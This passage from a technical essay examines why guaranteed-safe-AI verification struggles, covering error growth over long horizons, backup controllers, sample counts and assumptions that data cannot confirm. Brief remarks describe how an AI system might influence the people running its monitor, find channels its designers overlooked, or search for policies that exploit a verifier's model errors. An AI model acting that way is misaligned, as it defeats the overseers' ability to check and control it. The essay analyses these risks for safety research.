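Computed reachable sets can also widen exponentially, even when the model is exact. In *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023), Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan proved an upper bound on the width of these sets for known systems with neural controllers. The bound depends on the fastest rate of expansion, the width of the starting set and the error in bounding the network. Their program therefore splits a set where and when it is expanding fastest. On one benchmark it was 33 per cent more accurate than the best earlier splitting methods and took a quarter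 of the time. Splitting can remove only the excess width added by the computation, not the expansion of the real system.

### How feedback stops the growth

A controller that measures the state and corrects it can keep the error small for as long as it runs, because each correction restarts the growth from a small value. Suppose a correction comes every τ units of time and brings the system back to within δ of its plan. Between corrections the error is at most

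δe^(Lτ) + (ε/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1)

This ceiling grows with the time between corrections but does not depend on the length of the plan. With L = 2 and ε = δ = 0.01, it is 0.036 when corrections come every 0.5 units of time and about 6 when they come every 3 units.

Knuth and colleagues show the effect with one learned model and one set of plans. On their two-variable system, correcting at every step reduced the largest error in a run, averaged over runs, from 12.8 to 0.099. For their quadrotor, it fell from 0.020 to 0.003. The simulated quadrotor stays where it is when its controls are zero, so its errors mostly add up instead of multiplying, and the corrections made less difference.

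These results weaken one reply that Dalrymple and colleagues give to the objection that chaos makes the world impossible to model well enough. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if AI can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the two-variable system followed its plans closely even though its model failed badly without corrections. A capable AI system could also succeed by correcting its course as it goes, which would show that short predictions with feedback are good enough for acting in the world. A verifier that has to approve a plan in advance needs predictions that stay accurate over the whole plan without that feedback.

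### A chance of error at each step

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is only as strong as the model is reliable. In their example, the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step over a horizon of n steps. (They write ε for this probability, but p distinguishes it from the mismatch bound.) They conclude that if someone proves the system is safe relative to the model, we should believe it is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ.

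With p = 0.001, this probability is 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000. To reach 99 per cent over 10,000 steps, which take less than three hours at one step per second, p has to be about one in a million. These requirements are strict, but they tighten much more slowly than those from Grönwall's bound. Doubling the horizon requires halving p, whereas Grönwall's bound for the model with L = 2 requires a tenfold smaller ε each time the horizon grows by 1.15 units.

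For the formula to hold, p must be an upper limit on the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right at every earlier step. A limit on the overall chance of an error at each step is not enough. Suppose the model is certain to fail exactly once in 1,000 steps, and every step is equally likely to be the one. The chance of a failure at any particular step is 0.001, but the chance of getting through all 1,000 without one is zero. The formula can also overstate the risk. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the model is wrong from the start, and otherwise it is always right, the chance of no error is 99.9 per cent at every horizon. The formula also counts every error as harmful, although many would not be.

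Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a precise bound for systems that move at random between states. Suppose that from every state, the model's probabilities for the next state overlap with the true ones by at least 1 − p. Then the predicted and true distributions overlap by at least (1 − p)ᵗ after t steps, because each step keeps at least a share 1 − p of the remaining overlap. The condition has to hold even from states that nobody has observed.

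Earlier versions of the result added up the errors instead of tracking the overlap, and some of their limits were meaningless. If a system earns between 0 and 1 points at each step, and points lose 1 per cent of their value per step, the total can never exceed 100. For p = 0.02, the older formula limits the error in the model's estimate of that total to 198. Lobel and Parr's formula limits it to 66, and they show that no smaller limit would be correct.

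The example from Dalrymple and colleagues is exact for a harm that is irreversible and equally likely at every step. Suppose the model predicts that a system in a safe state stays there forever, but in reality the system has a probability p at each step of entering an unsafe state it can never leave. The probability that it is still safe after n steps is then exactly (1 − p)ⁿ.

The illustration does not apply directly to a neural ODE, which predicts one exact state. The real state will almost never match that prediction exactly, so the model is wrong at nearly every step and p is close to 1. The illustration needs a model that predicts a set of states, or a probability distribution, wide enough to cover what usually happens. The width of each prediction then accumulates in the reachable sets, as Grönwall's bound describes. A longer horizon therefore weakens the guarantee both by widening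 the reachable sets and by making it more likely that the real system has left them.

### How hard it is to compute far ahead

With a perfect model, a longer horizon still makes the proof harder to find. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied neural networks that turn four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, with layers at most four neurons wide. They apply such a network to its own output again and again. The question is whether any starting point in a given box reaches a given target box within T steps. With the width fixed at four, the difficulty depends only on the time limit:

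- If T is written out as T tally marks, so that a longer horizon makes the problem itself longer, the question is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a suitable description of a trajectory that reaches the target, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.
- If T is written in binary digits, the question is NEXP-complete, a much harder class. Twenty digits are enough for a million steps, so the work can grow exponentially with the length of the problem.
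- If there is no time limit, the question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

The proof makes the network run a computer program. Two of the four numbers store the program's state and data in their base-4 digits, a third is scratch space, and the fourth records whether the starting point was a valid piece of data. Each pass through the network carries out part of the program. The network reaches the target if and only if the program finishes, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program finishes. To move along its data, the network multiplies a number by four, as in the chaotic example. Bournez and colleagues point out that an error of ε in each step would become about 4ᵏε after k steps, so their construction has to be exact.

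The three levels carry over to neural ODEs with five state variables, if a solver integrates them in fixed steps by a particular method. In these ODEs, the rule for the rate of change may switch at every unit of time. Whether the exact, continuous solutions can be as hard to analyze is an open question.

These results all concern the worst case. Bournez and colleagues designed their networks to act as computers, and they acknowledge that the analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers perform on trained networks. They also believe, but have not proved, that the two harder levels would disappear for networks that never increase the distance between states. A verifier can often avoid the exact question by computing a sound over-approximation.

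In an appendix, Bournez and colleagues go further and attribute the slow verification of neural ODEs over long horizons to the problem itself rather than the tools. The run times reported by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues only partly support this, since one tool was more than 20 times faster than another on the same cart and pole. The theorem does rule out a general method that gives exact answers for every small model at every horizon.

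### Short horizons and backup controllers

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI suggest avoiding long horizons. Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier had approved it again. If a monitor found signs during that period that the world model was inaccurate, a trustworthy backup would take over. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a co-author of that proposal, argues that guarantees would be useful even if they were possible only over short horizons.

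Renewing a proof helps because engineers measure the state again each time, which removes the accumulated error, and because they can stop if the measurements disagree with the model. Renewal does not in itself reduce the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is 0.001 at each step, independently of the other steps, the model has a 90 per cent chance of being right throughout a 100-step proof. Over ten such proofs in a row the chance falls to 37 per cent, the same as for one proof over 1,000 steps.

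The essay's main example is the design in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). An unverified advanced controller proposes a command. A second unverified controller builds a complete backup plan that starts with that command and might end with a car parked at the side of the road. A decision module then checks the plan against a model of the car. The plan must be "permanently safe", meaning that if the car follows it and then repeats the last command forever, it never enters an unsafe state under any disturbance the model allows. If the plan passes, the car carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the car continues with the last plan that passed.

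The car therefore always has a safe plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module is correct. In their simulations, neural networks with direct control of a group of F-16 aircraft caused a collision. With the decision module in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

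The essay explains that the advanced controller then needs checking only over a short horizon of at least two steps. The check on the backup plan still covers all future time, but that plan's distant future is easy to predict. The model has to be accurate for the few seconds the car takes to stop, and after that almost nothing changes. This is a gain, but the premise about the mismatch remains, since Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate model for the check.

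The gain also depends on a safe state that the system can always reach. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that fast aircraft could circle without crossing each other's paths until a human intervenes, but circling is safe forever only in a model that leaves out fuel. The essay recommends guaranteed safe AI for domains that have solid science behind them and are "not dominated by chaotic dynamics", such as electrical grids and supply chains. A grid that stops supplying power is not in a safe state, so its backup would have to keep it running, and someone would have to prove that the backup is safe over a long horizon.

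Engineers disagree about how much they need to know about a backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that verifies the backup, the monitor and the switch between controllers very thoroughly, and another that makes no assumptions about the backup. Its example of a backup comes from Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground by performing a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. Pilots can test such a manoeuvre many times, but the equivalent is harder to identify for an AI system that manages a supply chain.

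The safety theorem for the black-box design also assumes that the advanced controller affects the world only through the commands that the decision module checks. This assumption is reasonable for a car's controller. An AI system that writes text for people might also influence the people who run the monitor and the backup, and a check against a model that leaves out this influence would not detect it.

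A monitor has to warn early enough for the backup to work. When errors grow exponentially, making the monitor more sensitive adds little warning time. With ε = 0.01 and L = 2, in the worst case the error takes about 1.1 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 1. A monitor that detects an error of 0.01 instead of 0.1 gives only about one more unit of warning.

Some harms appear long after the action that causes them, and the prediction horizon must cover that whole delay, however often engineers verify the system. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. Each decision takes a moment, and engineers could verify the system again every minute. But the harm from a dangerous sequence might appear only weeks later, when the laboratory has already shipped it and no backup controller can recall it.

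A check on the action itself can sometimes replace the long prediction. The essay proposes guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which requires no forecast of an epidemic. The guarantee depends on the biological premise that a virus without such a protein cannot infect anyone, and on a model of proteins accurate enough to perform the check.

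## How the data requirement grows with the number of variables

The transfer argument requires a mismatch bound that holds at every point of a region, but engineers can measure the real system at only finitely many points. The number of measurements they need depends most on the number of variables. It is modest for two or three variables, but for a hundred it is more than any experiment could supply, unless engineers know something more about the system.

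### Why samples must lie near every point

Suppose engineers test a learned model at many points, find no error at any of them, and know that the error f − g has Lipschitz constant L. (Whether anyone can know L is a separate problem.) The true error at each point could still be L times the distance to the nearest test point, because such an error is zero at every test point and never steeper than L. At the point farthest from all the tests, a distance b from the nearest one, this error reaches L·b, so no method can prove a smaller bound on the mismatch from these measurements. The formula from the robot-planning experiments, ε = L·b + e, therefore gives the smallest bound that can be proved when the measured error e is zero.

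Sharf (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Data-Driven Inference of the L2-gain*, uses the same construction to study a system's gain, which is the largest ratio between the size of its output and the size of its input. Some control methods require only the gain. Although it is a single number, Sharf proves that bounding it closely takes roughly as many samples as learning the whole system to similar accuracy, because a hidden bump anywhere could change the gain.

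Proving that an error is the largest can take far more evaluations than finding it. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, illustrate this with a constant function. One evaluation finds its maximum, but certifying that maximum to accuracy ε takes about (L/ε)^d evaluations, where L is the Lipschitz constant and d is the number of variables. They show that certification takes fewer evaluations when the function lies far below its maximum over most of the region, because sparse samples suffice there. A model that is equally accurate everywhere gets no such reduction, because its error is close to the maximum throughout the region.

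### Counting the samples

A comparison of volumes gives a minimum for the number of samples. Suppose each of d variables ranges from −1 to 1, so that the region is a cube of volume 2^d, and every point must lie within a distance r of a sample. The points within r of one sample form a ball of volume V_d·r^d, where V_d is π^(d/2)/(d/2)! for even d. The balls around N samples have a total volume of at most N times this, and together they must fill the cube, so

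N ≥ 2^d / (V_d · r^d)

For r = 0.5, a single ball fills about 2 per cent of the cube when d = 4, and less than a ten-millionth of it when d = 12. Balls must overlap to cover the cube, so real arrangements need more samples than the minimum these volumes imply. The table compares that minimum with the number of samples in a regular grid fine enough to cover the cube.

| Variables | Minimum number of samples | Regular grid |
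|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52 | 256 |
| 12 | 13 million | 14 billion |
| 14 | 450 million | 4 trillion |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁹⁹ | 10¹³⁰ |

A fixed distance r of 0.5 arguably becomes stricter as variables are added, because the corners of the cube move away from its centre. A corner is 2 units from the centre with four variables and 10 units away with 100. If r grows in the same proportion, to 2.5 for 100 variables, the minimum is still about 9 × 10²⁹ data points.

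We count every input of the dynamics as a variable, including the controls. The two-variable system of Knuth and colleagues has four inputs and used 9,000 training samples, and their quadrotor has twelve inputs and used 9 million. These figures are not directly comparable with the table because the regions were not cubes. The quadrotor's three angles varied by only 9 degrees either way. Even if we ignore the angles, covering the other nine inputs takes at least 79,000 points at a distance of 0.5. That distance is realistic because, with their estimate of about 0.216 for L, a mismatch bound of 0.134 allows a distance of at most 0.62.

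The number of samples needed is very sensitive to L, the steepness of the error. If a better model halves L, each sample covers twice the distance, and the minimum for 12 variables falls from 13 million to about 3,100. If the error is so flat that a distance of 3.5 is acceptable, one sample in the centre covers the whole cube. So a large number of variables makes a mismatch bound impractical only when the error could vary independently, and steeply enough to matter, in many directions.

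### Learning a small neural network exactly

Real dynamics might have a compact description, such as a modest neural network. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) proves that knowing this, rather than only a Lipschitz constant, would not in general let a learner use far fewer samples.

Their theorem concerns networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Take all such networks with d inputs, k layers of at most 3d neurons, and coefficients whose size is at most c in the ℓ^q norm. (For q = ∞ this means that no single coefficient exceeds c, and smaller values of q restrict the coefficients more.) Suppose an algorithm can recover every function in this class, from m samples, with an error of at most ε at every point of the cube from 0 to 1. Then

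m ≥ (Ω / (32·d·ε))^d

where

- Ω = c^k · d^(1−2/q) / (8·3^(2/q)) if q is at most 2;
- Ω = c^k · (3d)^((k−1)(1−2/q)) / 48 if q is at least 2.

The data requirement holds even if the algorithm knows the architecture and the limit on the coefficients, has unlimited computing time, and receives samples free of noise. The algorithm may also use randomness and choose each sample based on earlier ones, so active learning does not avoid the requirement.

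Berner and colleagues give the example of a neural network with 15 inputs, seven layers and coefficients up to 2. Learning it to an accuracy of 1/1024 requires more samples than there are atoms in the universe, about 10¹⁶⁰ by their formula. Even a network with three layers and coefficients up to 1 requires at least 330,000 samples at that accuracy if it has four inputs, and about 2 × 10²² if it has twelve.

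The theorem is weaker when larger errors are allowed. For twelve inputs, three layers, coefficients up to 1 and an error of 0.1, which is close to the mismatch bounds in the robot experiments, the formula requires less than one sample, so it rules nothing out. With a fourth layer, it requires 7 × 10¹⁶ samples. If the coefficients obey the stricter limit for q = 2 with c = 1, the formula requires nothing until the error ε falls below about 0.0001. Berner and colleagues note that under strong restrictions on the coefficients, the exponential growth starts only at very small errors.

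The theorem also shows only that no algorithm succeeds on every network of this kind, so a particular network could still be easy. And it depends on measuring the error at its worst point. If a small average error is enough, the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially with d. The two kinds of error can differ a great deal in practice. When Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable, the network's average error was 0.0028 and its largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much.

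Other classes of function are much easier to learn across the whole domain. A polynomial of degree at most two in 12 variables has 91 coefficients, so 91 well-chosen, noise-free measurements determine it exactly. In 100 variables it takes 5,151. The number of measurements needed depends on how much functions in the assumed class can differ between the samples when they agree at the samples. Functions in a class of neural networks can differ there almost as much as functions constrained only by a Lipschitz constant.

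### Staying near recorded trajectories

Engineers can keep the system close to movements they have already recorded instead of collecting samples across a whole cube. This let Knuth and colleagues train a model of their robot arm on only 2,475 samples. The model has 14 inputs, seven joint angles and seven controls, and covering the full cube would have taken at least 450 million samples.

A system that stays in a narrow tube around a recorded path needs fewer samples. Suppose the path is straight and 10 units long, the system stays within 0.3 units of it, and every point the system can visit must lie within 0.5 units of a sample. Thirteen samples spaced 0.8 units apart along the path are enough, whether the system has four variables or a hundred.

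But the 0.3 distance combines the deviations of all the variables. If they all deviate equally, each of four variables may be off by 0.15, while each of a hundred may be off by only 0.03, so the controller has to be more precise when there are more variables. If the tube becomes wider than the distance a sample covers, samples along the path no longer cover all of it, and the number of samples needed again grows exponentially with the number of variables. The guarantee also covers only movements close to the recorded ones. That limitation matters little for a factory robot that repeats a task, but it matters a lot for an AI system that people want to use on problems nobody has solved.

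### Known physics, symmetry and monotonicity

Knowing how a system works can reduce the number of variables that need to be sampled. The simulated quadrotor's equations are linear in the controls, so doubling all the controls doubles their effect. An engineer who knew this could take one measurement at each state with the controls at zero and one for each of the six controls, then calculate the response to every other combination. Covering the six state variables at a distance of 0.5 takes at least 793 states, so the engineer would need about 5,600 measurements instead of 13 million.

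The simulated quadrotor also responds to its controls the same way wherever it is, and only its three angles matter. An engineer who knew about this symmetry as well would need at least 16 settings of the angles and seven measurements at each, or 112 measurements. The assumptions must be true for this to work. Air flows differently around a real quadrotor near the ground, so the symmetry fails there, and 112 measurements taken high up would not reveal the failure.

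Knowing only the direction of each influence can also help. In a monotone system, raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In some traffic models, for example, more cars on one road now never mean fewer cars on the next road later. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) divides the states into boxes. A measurement at the highest corner of a box gives an upper limit on the next step for every state inside it, and a measurement at the lowest corner gives a lower limit. The method therefore needs no Lipschitz constant, and the boxes can be large wherever loose limits are enough to prove safety.

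The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables if each variable has to be divided. Alavi and colleagues avoid this by applying the method to small parts of a network. They also prove that many non-monotone systems can be rewritten as networks of monotone parts, as long as every variable influences every other in a fixed direction. However, each part in their construction takes all the system's variables as inputs, so the number of boxes becomes large again unless most of the influences are zero.

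### Fewer dimensions than variables

Some systems can vary in far fewer independent ways than they have recorded variables. A video of a pendulum contains thousands of pixel values, but the pendulum's angle and velocity determine them all, so samples need to cover only a two-dimensional set, however many pixels there are. That smaller set is not enough if something else enters the frame, because the state can then leave it in thousands of unsampled directions.

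Control engineers often exploit such structure by proving safety for a reduced model with few variables and letting a tracking controller make the full system follow it. Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms*, derive a condition for such a proof to carry over, which earlier work had established for particular controllers, from a general theory of layered systems. Let b be the safety margin according to the reduced model, which is negative if the system is unsafe, and let V measure how badly the full system is tracking. The condition assumes that

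- V shrinks at a proportional rate of at least λ;
- b falls no faster than α·b + γ·V, where γ says how much poor tracking can hurt.

If λ is greater than α, the full system stays safe forever from any start at which (λ − α)·b is at least γ·V. These conditions require tracking errors to die out faster than the controller may use up the safety margin, and the initial margin to be large enough to absorb the initial tracking error. For example, with λ = 3, α = 1 and γ = 1, b must start at V/2 or more.

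The proof of safety now involves only a few variables, but V is a function of the full state. Engineers can prove that V shrinks if they know the full dynamics. If they know the dynamics only from data, the claim that V shrinks from every state is a worst-case claim about a system with many variables, so the same counting argument applies.

### Composing small verified parts

A system with 100 variables might consist of 20 parts with five variables each. If each part also receives two signals from its neighbours, a model of one part has seven inputs and needs at least 3,468 samples. The 20 parts together need about 69,000, a practical number, unlike 7 × 10⁹⁹. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) says that constructing safety certificates for large networks as a whole is intractable and recommends treating the networks as connected subsystems.

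The proof for each part has to assume something about the signals that part receives. In assume-guarantee reasoning, which goes back to Amir Pnueli in the 1980s, the proof shows that if a part's inputs satisfy an assumption, its outputs satisfy a guarantee. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) puts this into a general mathematical form that covers step-by-step machines, systems with random transitions and differential equations with inputs. ARIA, the British agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, supported the work with grants.

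For a safety claim, each part in a safe state must move to a safe state whenever its input meets its assumption, and its output in any safe state must meet its guarantee. Once the parts are connected, their guarantees and the assumption about the outside world must together imply every part's assumption and the guarantee claimed for the whole system. If these conditions hold, the whole system is safe, and nobody has to analyse it as one object.

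In a line of cars, each car's proof assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than a certain limit, and guarantees that its own car never does either. Each car's guarantee is the assumption that the car behind it needs, so one proof about a single car covers a line of any length. Parts can also depend on each other in a circle, because the argument proceeds step by step in time. If every part is safe now, all the guarantees and therefore all the assumptions hold now, so every part is safe at the next step.

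Claims that a system settles down need more care. To prove them, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases until the system is at rest. Capucci and Myers show that connecting parts can use up some of this decrease, that the losses add up over successive connections, and that the conclusion holds only if some decrease is left. A related condition for loops, called small gain, requires disturbances to shrink on each trip around the loop. Suppose a disturbance in part A causes one at most half as large in part B, which causes one at most 0.8 times as large back in A. After one trip, the disturbance is at most 0.4 times its original size. If the first factor were 1.5 instead, the disturbance could grow by a fifth on every trip. Each part's proof would still be correct, but together they would not prove that the whole system settles down.

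Capucci and Myers offer theory and leave practical implementations to future work. Other researchers have combined composition with data. In *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks*, Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei (2025) design controllers that stabilize networks with up to 2,000 state variables, using a single recorded trajectory from each part. Computation grows in proportion to the number of parts. They report that an earlier method that treats the system as a whole cannot handle more than five variables. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) uses a small-gain condition to obtain safety guarantees from noisy data.

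Zaker and colleagues need only one trajectory because they assume that the dynamics of each part are polynomial, that the engineer's list of possible terms includes all the real ones, and that the strengths of the connections between parts are known. Alavi and colleagues also assume known connections. Assuming known connections is reasonable for a power grid, where engineers built the lines, but harder to defend for a group of people, who can start to communicate in new ways, or for an AI system that might find a channel its designers overlooked. If the assumed connections leave out a real one, the proof for the whole system can be wrong even when the proof for each part is correct, and testing the parts in isolation will not reveal the error.

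### Guarantees that hold on average

Statistical guarantees avoid the exponential count because they are weaker. In conformal prediction, engineers keep some recorded cases out of training and measure the model's error on each. Suppose there are 999 of these calibration cases and the 990th smallest error is 0.2. If a new case comes from the same source, its error is at most 0.2 with a probability of at least 990/1000, or 99 per cent. This holds for any number of variables and any quality of model, because it relies only on the new case being equally likely to take any place in the ranking of errors.

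A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound gives confidence 1 − δ that the calibration cases were representative enough for a new case to fall outside the predicted set with probability at most α. If none of n calibration cases falls outside the set, the bound holds once (1 − α)^n is at most δ. For α = 0.1 per cent and δ = 0.2, that requires 1,609 cases, regardless of the number of dimensions.

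Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, apply this to reachable sets. They train a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, to remove noise from recorded states. It does this well for states like those in its training data and badly for others. The predicted reachable set at each time contains all states where the network's error is below a threshold determined from the calibration data. They tested the method on three simulated systems, aiming for a miss rate of at most 0.1 per cent at every time step with 80 per cent confidence. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the predicted set and the set found by sampling, divided by the area the two cover together.

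| System | State variables | Trajectories | Time steps | Miss rate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced oscillator (chaotic) | 2 | 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.08% | 0.887 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.091% | 0.827 |
| Two chemicals reacting on a grid | 8,192 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.008% | cannot be computed |

For the quadrotor, the predicted set covers only two of the six variables, its horizontal position and its height. The chemical system has 8,192 variables, far too many for a covering argument. Its miss rate was well below the target, and stayed below it in 491 of 500 random divisions of the data into calibration and test sets. But the guarantee is doubtful there, because the rule that Huang and colleagues use needs about 5,500 calibration cases per step to cover 50 time steps at once, even if none is missed. They describe setting aside a fifth of their 10,000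 trajectories, which provides only 2,000. More simulations would fix this, and the number required would be the same for 8 variables as for 8,192.

A guarantee can be valid but useless if the predicted set is too large. When Huang and colleagues trained the oscillator's model on 10 trajectories instead of a million, the miss rate stayed at 0.08 per cent, but the overlap fell to 0.07 because the calibration compensated for the bad model by making the predicted set very large. Even with two variables, an accurate set required far more data than a valid one.

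The guarantee is also much weaker than a sound over-approximation. It applies to each time step separately, so up to 30 per cent of trajectories could leave the predicted sets at some point over 300 steps. The guarantee is also an average over the starting states and inputs that the experimenters drew at random. If one run in 2,000 enters a dangerous region, the predicted set can leave out that whole region and still meet the 0.1 per cent target.

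### When a planner selects the errors

An average over random cases is informative about another random case, but a planner searches for the plan with the best predicted result rather than choosing at random. A prediction can be good because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans for steering a robot past an obstacle, all of which would actually leave a clearance of 1 metre. The model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Calibration on randomly chosen plans correctly shows that the model overstates the clearance by more than 1.16 metres in only 1 per cent of cases. The planner picks the plan with the largest predicted clearance, which is 2.62 metres on average. Subtracting 1.16 metres from that average gives a supposed minimum clearance of 1.46 metres, although the true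 clearance is 1 metre. The bound holds for 99 per cent of plans, but it fails for the selected plan with a probability of more than 99.99 per cent.

A more thorough search makes this worse. The average overstatement for the selected plan is 0.77 metres with 10 candidates, 1.62 with 1,000 and 2.43 with a million. The same problem would affect an AI system that searches for a policy its verifier will accept, if the world model came with only an average guarantee. An error rate measured on ordinary policies would become less informative about the selected policy as the search became more capable.

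Knuth and colleagues suspect that their ordinary planner exploited the model's errors in this way. It found plans for the robot arm in 0.17 seconds, while the planner restricted to the trusted domain took 1.55 seconds. The speed alone is weak evidence, since the ordinary planner was slower on their other systems, but its plans also had much larger errors.

The example exaggerates the problem by making all the plans equally good. If the true clearances also varied, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, the planner would mostly select plans that really were better, and the average overstatement would fall from 1.62 metres to 0.51. Selection causes the most overstatement when the model's errors are large compared with the real differences between plans.

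Engineers can also tighten the bound to allow for the search. If the 1,000 candidates come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and the bound fails for one plan in 100,000, the chance that it fails for at least one candidate is at most 1 per cent. Establishing such a bound with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 calibration cases. This works for a short list of candidates, but a planner with 10 options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ plans to choose from, so the number of cases needed again grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

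Another remedy is to calibrate on the plans that the planner selects. Engineers give it many random tasks, carry out its chosen plans and record the errors. The resulting bound accounts for this selection, however large the search was. But the engineers have to carry out plans before they have a guarantee for them. That is acceptable in a simulator or a padded laboratory, but not where one failure would be a disaster. The bound also applies only to that planner and that mix of tasks. If the planner uses the bound to choose its plans, it will choose different ones, and the engineers will have to calibrate again.

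A worst-case bound has none of these problems. It holds at every point of its region, including the points a planner would pick because the model is wrong there, so no search inside the region can find a point where the bound fails. This guarantee requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

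## Assumptions that no finite data set can confirm

In the mismatch bound ε = L·b + e, engineers can compute the distance b and the training error e from their data, but not L, because L limits how steeply the error f − g can change where nobody has measured it. A value for L is a regularity premise, an assumption about how smooth or simple the true dynamics are between the measured points. Assuming that the dynamics are polynomial or monotone serves the same purpose.

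### A bump between the samples

Suppose the learned model is g(x) = −x, and it describes a carriage that slides along a rail back to the centre. Engineers measure the carriage's real rate of change at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, and every measurement agrees with the model exactly. The point 0.5 lies in the middle of a gap, at a distance r = 0.05 from the nearest measurements. The true dynamics could still be

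f(x) = −x + h · max(0, 1 − |x − 0.5|/r)

with h = 1. The added term is a triangular bump that is zero at every measured point and rises to 1 at x = 0.5. It changes where the carriage ends up. From a start of 1, the model's state approaches zero, while the real state falls to about 0.524 and stays there. A burr on the rail could have this effect.

The bump rises by 1 over a distance of 0.05, so its slope is h/r = 20. If the engineers assume L is less than 20, they rule out the bump. If they allow L to be 20, the mismatch bound becomes 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the proof has to cover a carriage that gets stuck. The measurements are the same with or without the bump, so the engineers cannot use them to choose between these assumptions.

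The argument works for any finite set of measurements. Some point always has no measurement within some distance r, so a bump of radius r fits around it. The bump can have any height, so L can be arbitrarily large without changing any measurement. Therefore, no calculation from the measurements alone can give an upper limit on L. More measurements narrow the gaps but never remove them. Requiring a smooth curve doesn't help either, because a cosine-shaped bump of the same height and radius has no corners, and its steepest slope is about 31.

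A single recording of the carriage sliding past 0.5 would reveal the burr if there were only one state variable. With two or more, each recording follows a curve through the region, so the recordings can miss bumps that lie between the curves.

### What data can refute

Data can show that a proposed Lipschitz constant is too small. If two outputs differ by 1.5 at inputs 0.1 apart, the average slope between them is 15, so no constant below 15 can be right. Measurement errors lower this bound without removing it. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) divides the smallest possible output difference, given the errors, by the largest possible input difference. If each output could be off by 0.1 and each input by 0.01, the constant must still be at least (1.5 − 0.2)/(0.1 + 0.02), or about 10.8.

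Given a constant L, one can test new recordings against old measurements. Each old measurement restricts the unknown error function to a cone that widens with slope L away from the measured point, and the function must lie inside every cone. If the error is zero at 0.45 and 0.55 and L is 2, the error at 0.5 is between −0.1 and 0.1. If no function inside the cones could have produced a new recording, either the recording came from a different system or one of the assumptions is wrong. A recording that does fit proves much less, since a different system could have produced it too. For this reason, Jin and colleagues call their condition "inapplicable for model validation".

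Statistical methods have the same asymmetry. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, estimates L from noisy simulations by finding the smallest constant with which some function fits the data acceptably well. This estimate is a lower limit on L with a chosen probability, and it converges to L as the data accumulate. Keslin explains that an upper limit would require sampling every point, because L is a maximum over the whole space. Choosing a lower confidence level raises the estimate, so it exceeds L more often, but the theorem does not establish how often.

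### Extrapolating to the steepest slope

Engineers who need an upper limit on L therefore have to extrapolate. The program that Knuth and colleagues used for their robots draws many batches of random pairs of points, computes the slope of the error between each pair and keeps the steepest slope from each batch. According to a theorem in extreme-value statistics, the distribution of these maxima can approach only three shapes as the batches grow. One of them, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper end, which equals L if the maxima follow that distribution. The program fits this distribution to the maxima, estimates its upper end and adds 1.96 standard errors.

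The program then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the fitted distribution with the observed maxima. The p-value is the probability that maxima drawn from the fitted distribution would differ from it at least as much as the observed ones do. The program rejects the fit if the p-value is below 0.05.

| System | Estimated upper end | Margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented two-variable system | 0.117 | 0.0007 | 0.56 |
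| Quadrotor | 0.205 | 0.011 | 0.43 |
| Robot arm | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 0.156 | 0.010 | 0.37 |

All four fits passed easily, but a p-value of 0.58 means only that the test found no sign of a bad fit, not that the fit has a 58 per cent probability of being right. The program also tests the curve on the same maxima it used to fit it, which makes the p-values higher than they should be.

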